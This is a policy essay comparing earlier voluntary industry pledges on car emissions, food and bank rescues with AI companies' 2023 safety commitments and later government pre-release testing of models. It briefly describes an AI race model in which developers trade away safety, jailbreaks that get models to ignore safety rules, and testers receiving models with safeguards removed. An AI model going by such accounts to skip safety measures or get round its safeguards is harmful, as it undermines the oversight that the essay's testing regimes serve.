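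Progress was good at first, largely because more buyers chose diesel cars, which use less fuel. It then slowed as cars became heavier and more powerful. New cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008, so the industry had delivered roughly 70 percent of the promised cut. The association had made the promise for its members jointly, and no company had its own share to meet. Manufacturers of large cars could leave the cuts to manufacturers of small ones, and had good reason to, since big engines were profitable.

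The Commission announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and the law followed in 2009. The law set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that exceeded its target had to pay 5 euros per car for the first gram, 15 for the second, 25 for the third and 95 for each further gram. One that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 10 grams would owe 710 million euros. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and below 120 in 2015. Official emissions fell by about 1.4 percent a year from 1995 to 2008 and by about 3.5 percent a year over the next seven years.

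Some of that acceleration would have happened without the law, because fuel was expensive, a recession pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several countries began to tax cars according to their emissions. A more serious problem is that the figures come from laboratory tests that manufacturers learned to exploit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted less than 10 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40 percent more by 2015. If so, real emissions fell by only about 10 percent in that time, while official emissions fell by 30 percent.

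The law was clearly better than the voluntary pledge at getting manufacturers to meet an emissions target. Its advantage in reducing actual emissions was much smaller, and may have been slight until the European Union introduced a more realistic test in 2017. A manufacturer could avoid the fine of 95 euros per gram equally well by building a better engine or by finding a better way to pass the test.

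### What English food companies would have done anyway

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations in England chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. A restaurant chain might promise to print calorie counts on its menus, or a brewer to put health warnings on its labels. Each signatory published a plan and reported on its own progress. 776 organisations had signed at least one pledge by June 2016.

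Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the Deal by asking whether each pledged action would improve health if a company carried it out, and whether the company would have done it anyway. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues applied both questions to the pledges on physical activity, and the team did the same for food and alcohol. To answer the second question, they read the plans and progress reports and coded each action as clearly under way before the company signed, possibly under way by then, or likely to have resulted from the Deal. This is a practical way to estimate what the Deal added when there is no comparison group.

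For food, the researchers judged that 37 percent of the actions were clearly under way already and another 37 percent possibly so. That leaves about 26 percent that the Deal probably prompted, or 63 percent if it also prompted all the doubtful ones. The range is wide because many progress reports were missing or vague. The coding would also miss cases where a company extended or sped up an existing programme because of its pledge.

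The new actions did not necessarily have much effect. The evidence on diet supports changing prices, restricting marketing and reducing sugar, but the food pledges included none of these. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response*, most of the actions on alcohol were ineffective, poorly reported or already happening. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) took the lack of impact in all four areas as established and tried to explain it. Companies had helped write the pledges and could choose which to sign, so they had little reason to pick any that would reduce sales.

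From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, set voluntary salt-reduction targets for food companies, monitored their progress and criticised those that fell behind. The Deal replaced this approach and gave the industry more freedom to set targets and check its own progress. In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues measured salt intake from urine samples, which don't depend on company reports. Men's average daily intake had been falling by 0.20 grams a year, but after 2011 it fell by 0.11 grams a year. For women the annual fall slowed from 0.12 grams to 0.07. The researchers estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018.

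The estimate assumes that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. The decline might have slowed anyway, because companies probably made the easiest reductions first, and bread with too little salt sells badly. But the timing is consistent with the estimate, and the comparison is useful because both programmes were voluntary. Companies seem to have done more when an official body chose the target and watched them closely.

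### Sugar in food and sugar in drinks

A few years later the British government introduced a voluntary target and a tax on sugar at almost the same time. From 2016 Public Health England, another official agency, asked companies to cut sugar by 20 percent by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. Companies that missed the target faced no penalty. In March 2016 the government announced a levy on soft drinks, to start in April 2018. Manufacturers would pay 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with at least 8 grams.

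By 2020 the average sugar content of the foods had fallen by about 3.5 percent, and that of the drinks covered by the levy by about 46 percent. A manufacturer could avoid the levy by cutting a drink's sugar from 5.1 grams to 4.9, and many did this before the levy took effect. The earlier growth in sales of low-sugar drinks does not explain the change. Peter Scarborough and colleagues at the University of Oxford estimated in 2020 that, without the levy, about half of soft drinks would have contained 5 grams or more of sugar in early 2019, compared with the actual share of 15 percent.

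The gap between 3.5 and 46 percent exaggerates how much more a tax achieves than a voluntary target, because sugar is harder to remove from some foods than from drinks. A drinks company can replace sugar with a sweetener, but sugar also gives a cake its bulk and makes up around half of a typical milk chocolate bar. Companies cut more sugar without a tax where change was easier, by about 15 percent in breakfast cereals and 13 percent in yoghurts. The levy exempted milk-based drinks, so their makers had only a voluntary target, yet the sugar content of these drinks fell by about 30 percent between 2017 and 2020. The Treasury had said it would review the exemption in 2020 in the light of the makers' progress. They therefore faced a specific possible tax, a review date and a government that had just shown it was willing to impose such a tax, which is close to the situation that Segerson and Miceli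 modelled.

### Fourteen banks and a failing fund

Convening has worked quickly, and at great expense to the participants, when they stood to lose from inaction. At the start of 1998, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had less than $5 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion of assets, most of them bought with borrowed money. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August, prices moved against the fund in almost every market at once, and by late September it had lost most of its capital.

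If LTCM had defaulted, its creditors would all have seized their collateral and tried to sell it in the same few days. Prices would have dropped further, and each bank would also have lost money on its own similar investments. Estimates at the time put the likely loss for a large creditor at 300 to 500 million dollars. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street, brought the heads of the main creditor banks together in its building. It explained the danger it saw but offered no money. By the evening fourteen banks had agreed to put in about 3.6 billion dollars in exchange for 90 percent of the fund.

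Most of the banks paid $300 million each. A bank that expected to lose, say, $400 million if LTCM failed would pay $300 million to prevent that, but it would rather have the others pay. Free-riding was therefore as tempting as in any pollution agreement. But the rescue needed a large sum from a small group, so a few refusals could end it. A bank that believed its own refusal would end the rescue was choosing between paying $300 million and losing $400 million. Paying was also cheaper than it looked, because the banks were buying assets that would probably recover. They got their money back, with a modest profit, when they closed the fund in early 2000.

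The meeting also meant that no bank could refuse unnoticed. Bear Stearns, which handled the fund's trades, declined to contribute, and the other banks were furious. Three banks gave 100 or 125 million dollars. The rest had first planned to give 250 million each and raised their shares to fill the gap, so no refusal proved decisive. But the banks couldn't have known that beforehand, and they had only hours to find out. Each bank could see who had committed and how much, whereas a carmaker in 1998 had to wait years to learn whether its rivals were keeping their promise.

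LTCM might still have found a rescuer without the meeting. That morning the investor Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG had offered to buy out the fund for $250 million and put in almost $4 billion more. The offer lapsed after about an hour, when the fund's managers said they had no legal power to accept it in that form. Kevin Dowd, an economist critical of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1999 that the managers could turn Buffett down because they knew the Fed was assembling a more generous group. On his account, the meeting changed who paid and on what terms, and left the managers better off than the market would have. Defenders of the meeting reply that an hour was too short to settle such a sale and that no other buyer was in sight.

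## What this record implied for AI pledges in 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. The older record of plans, forecasts and pledges supports six predictions about what such companies would do next. These predictions rely on hindsight, since nobody published this list in 2023 and the right lessons are much easier to pick once the outcome is known. But nearly all the evidence behind them was already in print, and the table gives an observation that would count against each.

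| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers mostly keep promises to publish or test, and those that keep them were mostly doing so already | Signatories often skip these steps, or most of the new testing comes from companies that did little before they signed |
| They are least likely to keep costly promises that outsiders cannot check, such as promises about security | Inspections or leaked records show that companies kept these promises as well as promises to publish |
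| They loosen promises of costly restraint when rivals do not match them | Companies hold back profitable models for months while a rival sells comparable ones |
| They comply more when a law looks likely | Compliance stays the same after a threatened law fails |
| Shared forecasts of fast progress encourage investment more than they restrain it | Companies cut or postpone spending because of a joint forecast |
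| Convening produces common terms and documents that later laws can adopt | Legislators write AI laws that use none of them |

### Promises to publish, test and guard

Evaluators of the English Responsibility Deal judged that it had probably prompted 26 percent of companies' actions on food, 15 percent on physical activity, 11 percent on alcohol and 7 percent on health at work. A business participant told Knai and colleagues that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". AI developers could also promise what they were already doing. A commentary from New York University's Stern School of Business pointed out that all seven companies surely tested their products before release, and that only the use of outside testers was new.

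But a young industry might respond differently. In 2023 few developers had a settled way of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a pledge could have helped create one. Even among chemical companies, the American 33/50 programme probably sped up pollution cuts at plants that joined early, so a pledge may affect companies that were already willing to act.

Security promises are different because outsiders can see so little. King and Lenox describe how an industry programme can become a "smoke screen" that lets poor performers share the group's good reputation, but only while outsiders cannot judge each company's conduct. King and Lenox could judge it because American chemical plants have to report their releases, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI security is one of the harder cases because a developer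 may promise to protect its model weights, the file of numbers that contains a trained model's abilities, but can't publish the details of its defences without helping thieves.

Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, raised this problem in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an annotated copy of the White House announcement. Fist wanted companies to prove that they had met their commitments, because security on paper can differ greatly from security that works. But he noted that a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to train and had huge commercial value, so companies had their own reasons to guard the weights. This is a good objection, but a company's commercial loss from a theft may be much smaller than the harm the thief could do to other people. Companies would then spend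 some money on security, but less than the public would want. Secrecy also makes the prediction hard to test, since a low public score for security may only mean that a company discloses little.

### Restraint and forecasts

French businessmen ignored planners who asked them to expand more slowly. European carmakers promised lower emissions and then sold heavier, more powerful cars. DieselNet's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* records that the Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations missed the same target. An AI developer that delays a model likewise risks losing customers to a rival that does not.

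Even a developer that cares about safety may hold back only if others do. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, developers that are willing to commit take precautions only when their partner commits too. The model assumes this behavior, so it isn't evidence about real companies, but it reasonably describes a developer that wants to be careful without falling behind. Askell and colleagues add that a company that sees a rival trust it less has reason to trust that rival less in return. One company's decision to loosen a promise could therefore lead others to loosen theirs. This argument was easier to make by 2026, when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* made much the same one.

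Companies might still keep such promises for reasons other than their rivals' conduct. Askell and colleagues point out that employees of technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of their work, and warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way. A developer whose best researchers would resign over a broken promise has more to lose by breaking one than the carmakers did.

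The prediction about forecasts is based on the Japanese firms that doubled their capacity in a year and the chip makers that advanced faster than their own roadmap. If governments and developers jointly announce that AI will soon do much more, investors learn that a market is coming and slower developers see that they need to hurry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives another, theoretical reason to worry about shared information. It models teams racing to build a powerful AI. In a simple version, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its safety level.

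Suppose two teams each think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither knows how capable either team is, both choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both know how capable each team is, the stronger team can be only as safe as its lead allows. The lead averages one third, so the risk rises to 67 percent. The risk is much lower if the teams are less hostile. If each thinks the other's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, the risk is zero when neither knows these capabilities and 42 percent when both do.

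In the model, more information sometimes lowers the risk. If the less hostile teams each know only their own capability, the risk is 56 percent, and telling them about each other's lowers it to 42 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. A good forecast would remove some of that ignorance. The model is about safety, not investment, so it supports the prediction only indirectly.

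A forecast about AI can also include a warning, which a steel forecast did not. If a shared report convinced every developer that a disaster was likely and would ruin them all, they might slow down. Investors were already pouring money into AI in 2023, so a rise in spending after a joint forecast would not show that the forecast caused it.

### Threats of law and texts for law

The evidence on regulatory threat comes from theory, such as Segerson and Miceli's model of bargaining between a regulator and a polluter, and from cases such as milk drinks and cars. According to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), Volkswagen, Ford, Renault and other carmakers introduced fuel-saving ranges partly because a law was coming. Record oil prices and new taxes on cars also played a part. In July 2023 the White House was preparing an executive order on AI and the European Union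 was close to passing a law. If the threat of regulation makes companies more careful, AI developers should have taken the most care around then, and less if the threat later faded.

Companies in the Responsibility Deal cited avoiding regulation as a reason less often than reputation and social responsibility. They may have been giving the more flattering reasons, but concern for reputation could also lead AI companies to keep their pledges without a threat of regulation. That threat may be weaker in AI because, as Askell and colleagues note, AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

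Voluntary programmes have resembled later laws even when they achieved little. Coglianese and Nash (2006) observe that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act. The rules required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen and write a plan to prevent one. The European Union's 2009 law on car emissions explicitly followed the approach of the carmakers' failed commitments. AI legislators in 2023 had few agreed terms, so a document the main developers had already accepted would have been a convenient first draft.

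The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough by itself but would help build what formal regulation would need. It cited European product safety law, which since the 1980s has relied on technical standards to define phrases such as "sufficiently robust".

The resemblance to later law may be a coincidence. The chemical industry and Congress worked on accidents at around the same time and may have reached similar answers separately. Borrowing from a pledge can also be a mistake. The European law kept the laboratory test for emissions, and carmakers learned to exploit it.

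### How AI differed from steel, cars and chemicals

AI developers in 2023 had two advantages over most of the earlier industries. The first was that there were few of them. Fist thought that the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build a frontier model, whereas the 33/50 programme had written to thousands of companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, increasing the number of hostile teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability. Members of a small group can also easily see who has refused, as the banks that rescued Long-Term Capital Management found.

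Some AI leaders also feared their own technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chemical companies mostly feared for their reputation, and King and Lenox point out that an industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think instead of what it does. A developer that expects to suffer in a disaster has a better reason to prevent one. In 2018, without any government asking, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified. Fear can also give leaders a reason to race, because they may think the technology is most dangerous in a rival's hands.

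The large potential gains from being early make agreement among AI developers less likely. Drug companies also gain from being early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators and courts penalize them for failures. AI developers faced much weaker pressure from regulators and courts in 2023. The AI industry had few companies, but it lacked the other conditions that helped the American nuclear industry's safety institute succeed.

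AI also changes within months, while carmakers had ten years to meet a single target. If developers release a new model every four months and outsiders need a year to discover that one of them skipped a test, rivals respond three rounds late. That delay makes cooperation much harder to sustain in the two-developer game. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid progress might make a repeated game more like a single round, in which retaliation comes too late to matter.

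Finally, there was no agreed measure of harm from AI. Officials could measure kilograms of toxic chemicals or grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, but *Frontier AI Regulation* found no robust set of tests for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. A government that can't state a target in numbers will probably ask for procedures, as Responsible Care did, and a company can follow a procedure without becoming much safer.

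The comparison with earlier industries is therefore most reliable for promises to publish and test, where the incentives were much the same. It is less reliable for promises of restraint, because the small number of AI companies and their leaders' fears could have produced the kind of agreement that carmakers never reached. The large potential rewards and the speed of change still made such an agreement unlikely.

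### What people expected in July 2023

Most commentators who welcomed the pledges saw them as a beginning. Adam Kovacevich, who led a technology industry group, told Fox Business that they put safeguards in place while Congress worked on a law, and called them "not a permanent solution". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the pledges might shape later rules.

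Nonnecke (2023) made the fullest case for optimism in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*. She argued that the promised tests and reports would create records that the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence against companies that deceived consumers. She also argued that voluntary disclosure would avoid the legal challenges a mandate might face. A court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements because it compelled speech, and a law requiring AI companies to open up their data and models might fail for the same reason. Yet six days earlier, Tech Brew (2023) had reported that neither Nonnecke nor the linguist Emily Bender expected much from the commitments, and that both looked to the Commission instead. Nonnecke's optimism seems to have depended on a regulator using the pledges.

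Sceptics doubted that the companies would face any consequences. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) criticised the lack of deadlines, independent audits and penalties, and said that even improved pledges would be no substitute for legislation. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and Morar and Trivedi warned that this might take a long time in the United States. Paul Barrett of New York University told VentureBeat that the pledges were an important first step but that Congress had to act because nobody could enforce them.

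*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, which Ee and O'Brien wrote for the research organisation GovAI, left open whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". It also pointed out that the pledges did not specify how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or how a company should decide whether to let anyone download one. Promises about these decisions would have required the companies to give up the most.

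The hopeful and sceptical commentators mostly agreed that a law should follow the pledges, but disagreed about whether the pledges would make one more likely. The experiments in which modest voluntary programmes weakened support for strict regulation favour the sceptics. A pledge can also delay a law and then influence its contents, as the European carmakers' promise may have done.

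## The White House commitments and the Bletchley summit, 2023 and after

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is three pages long and lists eight promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all accepted it in July 2023. The table compares each promise with what developers did before and after that date.

| Promise | Before July 2023 | Afterwards |
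|---|---|---|
| Test new models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using outside experts as well as staff | OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 | Government institutes began testing models too |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Contacts were mostly informal | Four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 |
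| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees | Developers already had commercial reasons to do this | Companies published little about it |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | OpenAI opened a "bug bounty" scheme in April 2023, but not for flaws in what its models say | Google and Microsoft opened schemes for AI products in October 2023 |
| Mark AI-generated pictures and sound | Adobe, Microsoft and others founded a standards group in 2021 | Google released a watermarking tool in August 2023 |
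| Publish each new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | OpenAI published a long report of this kind on GPT-4 | Such reports became usual among the leading developers |
| Research bias, privacy and other harms to society | Most signatories had research teams | The teams continued their work |
| Use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change | Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Hard to tell apart from ordinary product development |

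Developers had at least started on most of these practices before they promised them. A practice at OpenAI could still be new to Amazon or Inflection, so the pledge may have spread some good ones between companies. But it probably had little to do with some of the later steps. Google released its watermarking tool only five weeks after the pledge, so its engineers must have begun work well before it.

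The Frontier Model Forum is a better candidate for something the White House brought about. The companies had promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety standards, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one, a non-profit industry association. They must have discussed it before the pledge, but the White House had been talking to them before then too. The official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records that the president and vice president had called in the heads of the same four companies in May. These were also the leading developers of the time, so they might have formed the association without the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members did not sign a formal agreement to share information about threats until March 2025, 20 months after the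 pledge.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies that signed. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House changed the terms for these later signers. In the original July 2023 version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, a threshold that a company like Salesforce might never reach. From September 2023, they applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

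The researchers split the eight promises into 30 indicators worded from the pledge, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. A company got one point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. That is only moderate agreement, because two people each awarding points at random half the time would agree on about 50 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the promises. It isn't obvious, for instance, what counts as advancing privacy.

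The average score was about 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each got 67 percent. IBM was the only other company above half, and Apple came last with 13 percent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the top six scores, averaging 74 percent against about 40 for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical guidance that may have helped its members. But they were also large or well-funded developers with whole teams working on safety, and all six had signed in the first round. Signing early evidently did not guarantee a high score, since Inflection, the seventh company in that round, scored 37 percent, level with the lowest of the September signers. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, leaving it without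 the people to do the work.

The 16 companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Each could earn one point on each of three indicators, and together they earned eight of a possible 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and eleven companies got none. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

This fits the prediction that companies are least likely to keep costly promises that outsiders cannot check, but the support is weaker than it looks. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta gives away the weights of its main models, so it needs to guard them only until release. And a company that keeps its defences secret gets a zero however good they are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish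 what they did. They add that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it does not show how secure they are.

Some of the high scores are equally uninformative. The average for marking AI-generated pictures and sound was 92 percent, but companies that made no such products got full marks automatically. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. All 16 got the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute.

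A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company did something. OpenAI got full marks for testing, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its GPT-4o tests through in a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the same article, thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

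The study's main gap on additionality is that it has no scores from before the pledge or for developers that never signed. The pledge could explain at most five of OpenAI's 25 points if the company would have scored 20 in June 2023, but as many as 15 if it would have scored 10. AI companies did not have to file the kind of plans and progress reports that evaluators of the English Responsibility Deal relied on. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within six months of a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

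The law was changing at the same time. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the largest developers to report their safety test results to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement was legally binding because it was made under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies, a company that tested its models may have been keeping a promise, obeying the order or protecting its customers.

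### Safety policies for Bletchley

The effect of the British government's request is easier to trace. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies did so on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Six competitors are very unlikely to have published policies on the same topics on the same day without being asked, so the documents are a clear effect of convening.

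On the same day, the government published its own list of 42 good practices in nine categories. A group of 15 researchers quickly compared the companies' policies with this list, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published the results through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The researchers gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for the others. The table compares these scores with the same companies' later scores for the White House commitments.

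| Company | Policies for Bletchley, October 2023 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the later study) | 75% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% |

These percentages slightly overstate how well the companies did. A policy so vague that the researchers answered "maybe" to all 42 questions would have scored 50 percent, more than Meta got. However, companies also lost points for practices they may have followed but did not mention. Amazon's document, for example, was short, and Anthropic seems to have misread a question about training data as one about its users' data.

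Amazon and Meta are at the bottom of both sets of scores, even though different people produced them using different lists. This suggests that the scores mostly measure lasting differences between the companies, such as how much each cares about safety or how readily it writes about it. Those differences existed by October 2023, three months after the first pledge, and probably predate it.

The UK government's list, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also partly described what the industry was doing, since officials wrote in it that some developers were already implementing some of the practices. All six companies met the recommendation to conduct AI safety research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that this recommendation was too broad to be useful. None met the recommendations to let outsiders examine training data or to prepare for withdrawing a model quickly after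 serious misuse. Only Anthropic had published a policy on when dangerous capabilities should make it slow down or stop, an early example of a safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that they were still preparing theirs.

Some critics thought the comparison set too low a standard. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote that none of the policies was close to adequate. The researcher thought most of the government's requests were fine but that some were missing, such as independent risk assessments, so on this view even a score of 100 percent would not have made a company safe.

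### A dispute over access

The promise to let governments test models before the public can use them has had a longer history. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the European Union and nine companies endorsed a plan for testing models before and after release. China had signed the summit's general declaration but did not join this plan.

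Official accounts of the plan differ. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's publication of the chair's statement, says that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website goes further, saying that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and had committed to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute on testing before release. Nothing obliged any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

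Within months the two sides were arguing over the details of testing. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a problem. In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their latest models before release, and only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

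He had a point. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers who start early may be examining something different from the final product. Giving outsiders access also increases the risk of leaks. But these difficulties were already known in November, when the companies endorsed the plan. They only had to make a general promise at the summit, and the hard bargaining started afterwards.

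Access then improved fairly quickly. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. The US government had set up its own AI Safety Institute, which announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. By December the two institutes had jointly tested a new model from each company before release and published the results.

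### Forty evaluations

The American institute survived a change of government, with a stronger focus on national security. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and renegotiated its two agreements. In May 2026 the centre signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The British institute, by its own count, had tested more than 30 models by December 2025.

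Neither figure shows how many models governments tested before release. Both institutes also test models after release, and the American figure counts evaluations, so a model that the centre examined twice may appear twice. The number of models tested before release could be well below 40.

The terms give testers considerable access. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the models could do for someone who bypassed them. Testers can also work in classified settings, which matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where a company's own staff may not know which answers are dangerous. Testers report what they find, but the company decides what to do about it.

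At least some tests have led to changes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and that it fixed them within one business day. This is unusually good evidence that the testing made a difference, since the company itself described both the finding and the repair. But the repair was cheap, and the company had strong commercial reasons to make it. It would be harder for a test to lead a company to hold back a profitable model for months.

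In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a further voluntary scheme for models that could be especially useful to hackers. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence for new models. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). For a company that releases a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would take up three quarters of the time between releases, and a 30-day wait a quarter. The shorter period makes companies more likely to take part, but it gives testers less time to find problems.

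Outsiders cannot judge how well the scheme works. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials later declined to release key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

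There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps hackers would help hackers. But secrecy removes one of the main benefits that testing could have for the race between developers. In the two-developer game, each developer tests if it is confident enough that the other will. A government could give them that confidence, without revealing any results, by announcing which models it had tested and for how long. If it announces nothing, a developer that takes part learns little about its rivals.

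### Meetings or money

Funding for the British institute came before the Bletchley summit, though the timing of the announcements makes it easy to credit the summit with creating both the British and American institutes. Sunak announced the British one a week before the summit, and the American one followed within days. But the British government had already promised £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the institute. It used the money to hire researchers from universities and AI companies. Convening could not have replaced them, because a company's promise to allow testing is of little use if the government has nobody who can test.

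Britain's difficulties in early 2024 show that money was not enough to secure access to models either. The institute had its budget and a growing staff, but developers still held back their newest models. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), yet it reached agreements with five leading developers.

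Convening probably explains part of the access. Developers had said publicly, in front of heads of government, that they supported testing, and each could see that its rivals had said the same, so it was awkward to refuse for long. Sharing a model for a few weeks is also a fairly small burden, and the company gets free advice from people with security clearances. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. It may value the tests, or it may think a small federal tester with no power to block a release is better than the alternatives.

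The American government also has power over these companies that the British government lacks. It buys their products, controls exports of the chips they depend on and can investigate them. Biden's reporting duty was in force when OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, so their agreements are weak evidence for the effect of convening alone. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the companies did not withdraw. Three more developers signed the following year, so the duty cannot have been the only reason companies took part. A general wish to stay on good terms with Washington is harder to rule out.

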